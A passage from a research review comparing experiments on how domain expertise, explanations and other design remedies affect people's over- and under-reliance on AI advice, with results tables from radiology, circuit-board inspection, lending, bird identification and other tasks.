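| Non-experts, score and heatmap (137) | 95.2% | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| Factory workers, score only (22) | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap (26) | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards that a person approved and the share of defective boards that the person caught. It is more informative than ordinary accuracy here because someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time.

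Heatmaps reduced both kinds of mistake in both groups, and the factory workers with heatmaps did best, as the proposal predicts. They did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. This is the most favourable result for the proposal among these experiments.

The results don't show that domain knowledge made the heatmaps more helpful. Non-experts with heatmaps did almost as well as factory workers without them. Workers with heatmaps reached 96.3%, compared with the 94.8% expected if the benefits of heatmaps and expertise had simply added up. The heatmaps' estimated effect was 7.7 points for workers and 6.3 for non-experts. Based on the published standard errors, that 1.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

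Which group gained more also depends on the measure. Heatmaps cut the share of wrong advice accepted from 34.2% to 20.9% among non-experts and from 13.6% to 3.1% among workers. The non-experts' drop was larger in percentage points (13.3 against 10.5), but the workers' drop was larger relative to where they started (about three-quarters against two-fifths). The workers' figures rest on few cases, because the AI was wrong on only five boards. Workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of 110 pieces of wrong advice, and those with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130.

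The groups differed in more than knowledge. The factory workers took part at work for their usual pay, while the online workers could earn a bonus for finding defects. Of the 861 people who started the online version, only half were included in the results. The rest dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or did the task carelessly, so the remaining non-experts were probably more diligent than most lay users.

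Non-experts could benefit because the heatmap showed them where to look and the reference photograph showed what should be there. Anyone can notice a missing component that way, so Senoner and colleagues chose circuit boards for the non-experts. They considered the comparison hardly possible for chest X-rays, because healthy patients' X-rays can look very different from one another.

### Heatmaps for radiologists

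The second experiment, in 2024, tested heatmaps on a task where users have no such reference. In it, 113 US radiologists with an average of 13.5 years' experience looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All saw an AI score, and some also saw a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the score.

| | Score only (61) | Score and heatmap (52) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
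| Wrong advice rejected | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The heatmaps reduced under-reliance but didn't help radiologists reject wrong advice. If anything, radiologists rejected less of it, though the AI was wrong on only five films, so the drop could be due to chance. D-prime, a measure of how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9 when calculated from these averages. The heatmaps mainly lowered the radiologists' threshold for accepting advice.

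Patients could still benefit from that. Going by the figures, false alarms fell from about 32% of the healthy films to 23%, while the radiologists missed no more lesions than before. The AI correctly classified 40 of the 43 healthy films, so following it more often would spare some healthy people a further scan. But a hospital that introduced heatmaps to help its radiologists catch the AI's errors would not get that benefit.

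The radiologists with heatmaps were right on about 79% of films, and the AI alone was right on 90%. This comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because the AI missed two of the seven lesions and they missed fewer than one on average. A doctor who thinks a missed lesion is much worse than an unnecessary scan has good reason to overrule software that calls a film healthy, even if the film usually turns out to be healthy.

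In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by a systematically biased model. Senoner and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy in that study by 1.5 percentage points compared with AI advice alone. They suggest the effect was smaller than in their own experiments because the clinicians had also seen explanations from the biased model, which may have lowered their trust.

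That may well be true, but it limits what the heatmap experiments can show. They tested systems that made a handful of errors. A hospital may not know that its software is biased, and that is when it most needs doctors to spot the problem from an explanation.

### Giving lay people expert knowledge

Factory workers differ from online participants in many ways besides their knowledge of circuit boards. Dikmen and Burns avoided this problem in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022) by giving expert knowledge to only some of their participants. They had identified this knowledge with the help of expert decision-makers. The participants were lay people who used an AI assistant to invest in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend money directly to each other online.

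Participants with domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their overall investing performance did not change. Losses elsewhere, for example from rejecting good advice, may have offset what they gained by avoiding bad advice. Or the wrong recommendations may have been too few, or cost too little, to affect the total.

*A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis (Dikmen, 2022), describes the same experiment or a very similar one. Of its 60 participants, some saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, some had an assistant with the knowledge built in, and some had neither. Here too, people with the knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but the thesis reports that they also performed better. With so few participants, an effect on performance could easily appear in one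 analysis and not in another.

This is the best evidence in this group of studies that knowledge itself helps people resist wrong advice. It doesn't show that knowledge makes transparency more valuable, because that would require a comparison with people who had the same knowledge but an opaque assistant. Reading expert guidance on a screen also differs from having years of experience, because an expert lender may see at once that a loan is unusual, while a lay person has to think to check the display.

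The experiment makes transparency and domain knowledge harder to separate, because software might supply some of the knowledge a user needs along with its advice. For example, a system could show a lay lender which warning signs experts look for. She could then compare its recommendation with those signs without needing a description of how the software works.

### Knowledge that people report themselves

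Two other studies relied on participants' own ratings of what they knew, which makes their results harder to interpret.

Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues asked 201 online participants to identify 19 plants and 13 animals in photographs. For each photograph, participants chose one of six names, saw the AI's ranking of the six and then chose again. About half also saw the probability the AI assigned to each name, as a percentage and a coloured bar. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated their ability to identify plants at 2.0 on average and animals at 3.4.

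| | Alone | With the AI's ranking | With ranking and probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The probabilities significantly improved accuracy for plants but not for animals, so they helped more where people knew less. This is the opposite of what the proposal would predict, although plants were the harder task and left more room for improvement. Within each set of photographs, the improvement didn't depend on how people had rated their knowledge.

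In the paper's title, the claim that uncertainty information "supports calibration with domain knowledge" is about people's confidence in their answers. Without the probabilities, people who rated their knowledge highly were more confident but not consistently more accurate. Confidence no longer rose with self-rated knowledge when people saw the probabilities. This was an improvement, because self-rated knowledge was a poor predictor of accuracy. But the researchers didn't count how often people accepted wrong suggestions or rejected right ones. Much of the gain in accuracy could have come from participants choosing the AI's first suggestion more often.

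Spillner and colleagues measured over-reliance. Their 298 online participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw information such as grades, family background and tuition debts, along with the prediction of a simulated AI that was right about 11 of the 15. About half of the participants also saw an explanation. Afterwards, participants rated whether they had the knowledge the task required.

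People who rated their knowledge higher reported more trust in the AI. But neither their self-rated knowledge nor the explanations significantly changed how often they accepted wrong advice. Reported trust and agreement with the AI had a correlation of 0.25, so trust accounted for only about 6% of the variance in agreement.

Each explanation highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. If the AI wrongly predicted that a student would graduate, participants saw three facts that supported that prediction. Even an experienced university adviser would have found little in the explanation to reveal the mistake. The study is therefore good evidence against this kind of explanation, but only weak evidence that experts can't use a sign of error when they get one.

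The experiment also varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction straight away or first had to commit to their own answer. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found that answering first reduced over-reliance, but here it raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view of it. Alternatively, people who had made the same mistake as the AI may have taken its agreement as confirmation. Participants who first answered alone were right 67% of the time, so they must often have been wrong before they saw any advice. The study did not measure under-reliance separately, so it can't show whether answering first also made people accept correct advice more often.

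### What experts think of their own ability

An explanation of how a system works might also change how experts see themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on this with professionals. In the first, 149 German estate agents estimated apartment listing prices. The second, run in 2025, asked 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers had repaid their loans.

For each case, participants decided whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Before they started, about half of them saw charts of how each feature affected the AI's predictions in general, such as how the predicted price of an apartment changed with its living space. They saw no explanations for the cases they had to decide.

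| | Estate agents, no charts | Estate agents, charts | Finance workers, no charts | Finance workers, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated own success rate by | 43.3 points | 29.3 points | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Cases delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Final result | average error of €335,426 | average error of €183,929 | 63.2% right | 66.0% right |

The estate agents were overconfident. Those who saw no charts expected about 54% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the listing price, but only about 11% did. The charts lowered the expectation to 44%, which was still far too high. The charts didn't significantly change the agents' view of the AI's accuracy, so the agents delegated more because they had less confidence in their own judgement.

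The researchers suggest that information about a system can help experts who overrate their own skill because they compare the AI's reasoning with their own. An agent who believes that the year of construction hardly matters may see that the AI gives it a lot of weight and begin to doubt her estimates for old buildings. In line with this, the effects appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's.

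Some of the improvement came from delegating more cases to a better predictor, but the estate agents also seem to have chosen better which apartments to delegate. If their errors on the apartments they kept and those they delegated had stayed the same, delegating 54% instead of 41% would have lowered their average error only to about €290,000. However, a few very expensive apartments can have a large effect on an average in euros. The agents would have done even better by delegating every apartment, with an average error of €113,524.

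In the finance experiment, the researchers knew from an earlier test which loans were easy, meaning that people usually judged them correctly, and which were hard. The charts lowered confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on hard loans and from 69.8% to 66.2% on easy ones. This widened the gap in confidence from 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points. The gap in accuracy was about 34 points, so the finance workers still had only a slight sense of which loans they were likely to misjudge.

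These experiments suggest how transparency and domain knowledge could depend on each other, since only people who already have a view of what determines prices can be surprised that the AI's view is different. But the experiments included no novices, who might also have lost confidence when they saw eight complicated charts. Participants also never saw a recommendation to accept or reject, so they could not over-rely or under-rely on the AI as those terms are usually defined. The closest equivalent to under-reliance was keeping a case instead of delegating it to the AI when the AI would have handled it better.

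The same process could do harm if the AI's logic were wrong. An experienced agent who saw that the AI relied on a meaningless pattern might dismiss it, or she might doubt her own sound judgement. The researchers acknowledge that misleading explanations could cause such doubt. Their AI was much better than the estate agents, so the experiments couldn't show how often this happens.

### Explanations and tested ability

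Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured ability by how well people did the task before seeing any advice. Their 274 participants were online workers, psychology undergraduates and other people at an Australian university. Each identified the birds in 12 photographs using a reference picture of each species, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on seven of the 12.

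One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, a third saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, and a fourth saw those similar photographs with highlights.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
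| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

No kind of explanation improved on showing the AI's answer alone. Explanations with similar photographs led people to accept more wrong advice. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, those who saw similar photographs with highlights switched to the wrong answer about 27% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw no explanation. Each participant's percentage is imprecise because they disagreed with the AI on only a few photographs. The researchers entered 50% for anyone who had no disagreements of the relevant kind.

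Casolin and colleagues then divided participants by whether they had started out less accurate than the AI or at least as accurate. The less accurate participants improved with the AI's help in every group, which is unsurprising because they had more mistakes to correct. Among the more accurate participants, only those who saw no explanation improved, and the evidence for that improvement was weak. These results don't support the idea that skilled users benefit more from explanations. However, everyone had reference pictures, so the more accurate participants may have been more careful rather than more knowledgeable about birds.

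In Chen, Liao and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants rejected wrong advice far more often when they saw similar cases, but those cases had labels showing the AI's prediction and the correct answer. Casolin and colleagues left these labels out to keep the amount of information equal across groups. Without the labels, two pictures of similar birds gave people no sign of whether the AI was right, and may have looked like support for its answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues also had participants think aloud, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

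Casolin and colleagues briefly describe two other experiments on the same question. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared several kinds of explanation in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain. Comparing highlights with examples gave conflicting results on whether they helped people understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty and rely on it appropriately. The two domains also involved different tasks, so a difference in results between them may not be due to domain knowledge.

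Morrison and colleagues varied participants' expertise, the AI's assertiveness, and the correctness of its explanations in a bird identification task. Example photographs that conflicted with the AI's answer were particularly deceptive. People may have used them to decide quickly whether to trust the AI, instead of examining the bird with them. However, the AI was much more accurate than many of the participants, so accepting its answers was a good strategy for them regardless of its explanations.

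### Comparing the results

The table shows what each study found about over-reliance and under-reliance. "Occupation" means that the researchers inferred people's knowledge from their jobs.

| Study | Participants | What they saw besides the advice | Measure of knowledge | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, circuit boards | 48 factory workers, 288 non-experts | Heatmap | Occupation | Fell in both groups | Fell in both groups |
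| Senoner and colleagues, chest X-rays | 113 radiologists | Heatmap | Occupation, no novices | No improvement, possibly a rise | Fell |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | Explanations, some from a biased model | Occupation, no novices | Explanations did not offset the bias | Unclear |
| *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* | Lay lenders | Expert knowledge | Supplied by the researchers | Fell | Unclear |
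| Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues | 201 online participants | Probability of each answer | Self-rating | Not counted | Not counted |
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 online participants | Highlights on three facts that fitted the prediction | Self-rating | No significant change | Not counted |
| *Knowing (Not) to Know* | 149 estate agents, 200 finance workers | The AI's general logic, with its predictions hidden | Occupation, no novices | Not measured | Not measured |
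| Casolin and colleagues | 274 online workers, students and others | Highlights, similar photographs or both | Accuracy before advice | Rose with similar photographs | No clear change |
| Wang and Yin | People in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain | Several kinds of explanation | Familiarity of the domain | Conflicting results | Conflicting results |

Over-reliance fell where people had something independent to check the advice against. Workers and non-experts could compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one, and the lay lenders had information about what experts look for. The participants who predicted students' results could see each student's data, but the explanations drew attention only to the facts that best fitted the AI's answer. Those who identified birds had reference pictures, but could not tell from the highlights or the unlabelled examples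 what would count as a mistake by the AI.

The choice of outcome also explains some of the disagreement. The radiologists' result is favourable on balanced accuracy or false alarms, but unfavourable on how much wrong advice they rejected. Similarly, the estate agents' result is favourable because they delegated more to an AI that was much better than they were.

Participants' expertise does not predict whether the results were favourable. Heatmaps helped people with no knowledge of electronics to reject wrong advice, but did not help radiologists with years of experience to do so. Knowledge could still matter, because Senoner and colleagues compared experts with non-experts only on circuit boards, where non-experts could check the heatmaps too. A harder test of the proposal would use chest X-rays, with radiologists and first-year residents as participants. Some participants in each group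 would see an outline of the suspected lesion and an earlier film of the same patient, and the rest would see only the software's verdict. The software would have to be wrong on far more than five films.

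## How other remedies compare

Even if explanations help radiologists more than first-year residents, other remedies might work better for both groups. These remedies change when people see the AI's advice, how often they see it, or who makes the decision. Some may also work for people who know little about the subject.

### Answering or waiting first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI systems adopted the idea under the name cognitive forcing functions. For example, X-ray software could hide its reading until the doctor has entered her own, until a few seconds have passed, or until she asks for it. This gives her a chance to think before she can accept the software's reading, so it mainly targets over-reliance.

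In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared forcing functions with ordinary explanations, using 199 crowd workers who made decisions about nutrition. The forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, benefited more than others. This is a personality trait, not domain knowledge, so a specialist who dislikes mental effort might gain less than a layperson who enjoys it.

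Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Spillner and colleagues found that participants accepted more wrong advice when they answered first. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) cite warnings from several studies that people who answer first may do better only because they agree with the AI more, even when it is wrong.

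Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In three experiments, people living in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants could ask for the AI's answer in one experiment and for its rating of how similar the faces were in another. The third experiment showed the AI's answer only if it contradicted the participant's first decision. The researchers compared each design with one that showed the AI's output next to the photographs from the start.

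None of the three designs significantly changed overall accuracy. People followed the AI's answer more when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. They followed it less when it contradicted a decision they had already made. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also reject more correct advice.

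When an AI is this accurate, being warier of all its advice adds more errors than it prevents. In 160 pairs of photographs, the AI would be right on 148 and wrong on 12. If someone's acceptance of both right and wrong advice fell by 10 percentage points, they would avoid about one error and make about 15 new ones. To make fewer errors overall, they would have to reduce their acceptance of wrong advice by more than 12 times as many percentage points as their acceptance of right advice.

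Having people answer before they see an AI's advice seems mostly to change how readily they accept it. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of product reviews, AI summaries swayed people most when they came first, and often changed nothing once people had read the reviews themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right.

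A doctor can enter her own reading before seeing the software's, even if she isn't an expert. But this takes time on every film, and it protects her from the software's errors only if her own reading is right fairly often.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose software would read 80 of 100 films correctly, but it withholds its readings of 20 films, only 8 of which would have been right. Of the 80 readings it gives, 72 (90%) are right. A doctor who accepts all 80 and correctly reads 16 of the remaining 20 films herself gets 88 right. A layperson who accepts the same 80 and guesses on the rest would get about 82 right.

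Abstention, in which the software withholds its reading in doubtful cases, is meant to reduce over-reliance, since users cannot accept a wrong reading they are not shown. Like a confidence figure, it works only if the software can identify those cases. Users must also judge them without the software's help, and these are the cases where domain knowledge matters most.

Using such a system may also affect how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 online participants, who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered each question, usually saw an AI's recommendation with reasons for it, and could then change their answer. One group always got advice. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and saw "No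 advice available" on two of the eight decisions. The researchers chose those two at random, so the remaining advice was no better than the first group's. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

| Self-rated financial expertise | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
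| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between the two groups, although the drop among people with lower self-rated expertise could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have lost interest when advice came every time. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if they always got advice, but went from 60.6% to 67.2% if the AI sometimes withheld it.

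Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), while the others reported no change. But in the researchers' statistical model, the lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

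These results concern under-reliance at most, because every recommendation was one of two good options and nobody could accept wrong advice. Many participants had already chosen the other good option, so they lost nothing by rejecting the advice. Rejecting it was a mistake when a participant's first answer was wrong, and in those cases the increase in acceptance among self-rated experts was only borderline significant (p = 0.055).

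People's performance before they saw advice made no detectable difference to the effect. Abstention may therefore suit people who feel like experts, whether or not they are. If a hospital introduced it for both residents and specialists, the less confident doctors might miss having constant advice.

### Responding to the user's trust

A system could try to correct a user's trust whenever it becomes too high or too low. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied doctors who diagnosed simulated patients and lay people with university degrees who answered science questions. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

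The doctors' trust was closely related to what they did on the next case. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. On their own, the doctors were right on 74% of cases and the AI on 71%, so neither always accepting nor always rejecting its advice made sense.

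The researchers then changed what participants saw according to their latest trust rating. The AI added a few sentences supporting its answer if the rating was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong if the rating was above 8. The ranges in the table cover the doctors and two groups of lay people, one of which used an overconfident AI. They include only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

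| Trust before the case | What the AI added | Change in the mistake it targeted | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reasons for its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| High | Reasons against its answer | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

A further test with 60 lay people used a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. Adapting to users' trust reduced the share of correct advice they rejected at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4%, and the share of wrong advice they accepted at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%.

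Over-reliance and under-reliance can both fall even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone whose threshold for accepting advice varies makes more mistakes overall than someone who is equally discerning but has a steady threshold. Showing people reasons for and against the advice at the right moments may simply steady their threshold. This would also explain why the method helped both doctors and lay people.

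Part of the benefit of supporting reasons may have come from waiting, since participants who saw them could not give their final answer for 15 seconds. In a separate test with lay people, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, without any added reasons. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was "thinking", did not help. But people could not use that time to consider the advice, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of the 15-second wait.

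The main obstacle is that a radiologist is unlikely to rate her trust after every film and may not learn the correct diagnosis for months. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the session instead. Their best estimate correlated at about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and none of the methods detected moments of very low or very high trust well.

They also point out that high trust isn't always a mistake, because the AI may be much better than the user at the task. A system that shows arguments for its advice only when the user is sceptical could also become a tool for persuasion. They recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

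### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which helps people weigh the options without recommending one. For example, if a doctor suspected that a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour, the software would list evidence for this, such as an irregular edge, and evidence against it, such as an identical shadow on an X-ray from five years ago. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, groups this approach with forcing functions because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

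If the system gives no recommendation, the doctor can't over-rely or under-rely on one in the usual sense. She can still give too much weight to weak evidence or miss a diagnosis she never thought of, so researchers would have to judge the method by her final decisions.

Related experiments have still shown people the AI's recommendation. In *Show me the evidence*, people checking facts saw evidence and explanations along with the AI's predictions. In *Adjust for Trust*, people saw the reasons against an answer along with the answer itself. These experiments suggest that counter-evidence can reduce over-reliance, but they don't show that hiding the AI's conclusion would reduce it further. Hiding part of an answer can even be less effective than showing all of it. In an experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, complete solutions from an AI reduced reliance on its wrong answers more than partial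 solutions did.

Evaluative AI demands more from the user than the other remedies do, because the user has to come up with possible diagnoses and interpret the evidence for each. It is close to the proposal, since it also combines transparency with domain knowledge, but it gives up any benefit from the AI's own judgement. That could be a large loss for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who were much less accurate than the AI. But they ignored most of the AI's corrections, so evidence might have persuaded some of them when a verdict alone did not.

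### Six designs side by side

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six designs in one experiment with 108 participants, 18 per design. Each participant answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time with one of the six designs.

The researchers stress that people followed the AI even when it was wrong, but their counts also show under-reliance. Participants gave up a right answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where the AI contradicted it. When the AI contradicted a wrong answer, they corrected it in only 200 of 481 cases (42%), rejecting 281 useful corrections. Participants' accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, but it would have reached 77.5% if they had always followed the AI.

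| Design | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's confidence shown beside an estimate of the user's own | Significant improvement |
| Explanation in text | Unclear |
| Highlights on the picture | Unclear |
| Chart of the AI's and the user's past performance | Unclear, at best borderline |
| User estimates their own confidence and the AI's | No significant improvement |
| AI asks questions about its suggestion | No significant improvement |

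Entries are marked "unclear" where the paper contradicts itself. The abstract lists text explanations and performance charts among the designs that improved accuracy. The results section instead reports that highlights improved accuracy and that the effect of the charts was borderline (p = 0.092). Both report that showing confidence helped.

The two designs that made people think more did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants also found the AI's questions less easy and less useful than text explanations. Forcing functions drew a similar complaint in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but they had a benefit there.

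Even the favourable result for confidence is tentative. People may improve a little just by considering a question for the third time, and there was no control group that did this without a new design. The researchers also tested whether each design improved accuracy, but did not test whether any design improved it more than the others. With 18 people per design, one design can easily reach significance and another miss it by chance.

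### Letting the better party decide

Most of these remedies assume that the person and the AI should work on every case together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using 420 mostly newer papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

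| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the better performer is chosen after seeing the results, which partly reflect luck. In the 2026 analysis, this comparison also rests on only 54 experiments, and the difference shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

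The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both parties when people were better than the AI (+0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

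| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

This supports the domain-knowledge half of the proposal, if "knowledge" means being good at the task, but it is less favourable to transparency. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to pay less attention to them. That advice may go too far, because the analysis averaged explanations that expose errors together with those that can't. It also had too few studies to test whether the effect of one factor depended on another, so it can't show whether explanations help experts in particular.

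In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report this only for the comparison with people working alone. Explanations would also produce this gain if they merely persuaded people to accept more advice from a good AI.

A more promising approach is to divide the cases between the person and the AI. Suppose 70 of 100 films are clear and 30 are blurred.

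| | Clear films (70) | Blurred films (30) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Doctor alone | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Software reads the clear films, doctor the blurred ones | 68 | 24 | 92 |

Neither over-reliance nor under-reliance can occur, because the doctor never sees any advice from the software. She doesn't need to understand the software, but she has to be good at reading the films it leaves to her. The hospital has to know how accurate she and the software each are on each kind of film, and it needs a reliable way to sort the films beforehand.

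Researchers have rarely tested dividing the work between people and AI in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did so. On average, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on the same comparison (p = 0.031). But those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

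AI agents also searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. A second AI system checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no errors in the extracted figures. The researchers call for larger independent checks.

Dividing the work has drawbacks that accuracy figures don't show. Nobody checks the software's readings of the clear films, so its two errors there go uncorrected. A doctor who reads only blurred films may also get out of practice at reading clear ones. Where the law requires a person to oversee each decision, a hospital may not be allowed to leave any films to the software alone.

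### Direct comparisons with the proposal

Few of these experiments compared experts who got explanations with experts who got another remedy.

| Remedy | Did researchers compare it with explanations? | Whose decisions did they study? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering or waiting first (Buçinca and colleagues) | Yes | Crowd workers |
| Withholding advice (Wolczynski and colleagues) | As an addition to explanations | Online participants who rated their own expertise |
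| Responding to trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Yes | Doctors and lay people |
| Six designs (Chen, Luo and Sra) | Yes, but without testing the differences in accuracy | Participants not grouped by knowledge of diabetes |
| Dividing the work (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Only across separate experiments | Many kinds of participants |

The experiment with doctors in *Adjust for Trust* comes closest to a direct test of how transparency affects domain experts. One group of 20 never saw supporting reasons, another saw them on every case, and a third saw them only when their trust was low. Doctors who saw them on every case made less accurate final decisions than those who never did, while those who saw them only at low trust did better.

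The groups were small, though, and GPT-4o had written a few sentences supporting each diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. Even an expert has little chance of spotting an error from such explanations. All three groups also saw the AI's confidence, which was accurate, so the experiment tested what explanations add to accurate confidence figures. The most successful group also saw explanations, but less often.

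Wolczynski and colleagues also tested an addition to transparency. Both groups read reasons for the AI's advice, but in one group the AI sometimes gave no advice. Self-rated experts in that group took more of the advice than those in the other group.

Neither experiment gave experts explanations that make errors visible, as the highlighted paths did in the mazes. A fairer comparison would have radiologists read the same films, with some receiving these explanations and others a different remedy, such as entering their own reading first or getting no advice on doubtful films.
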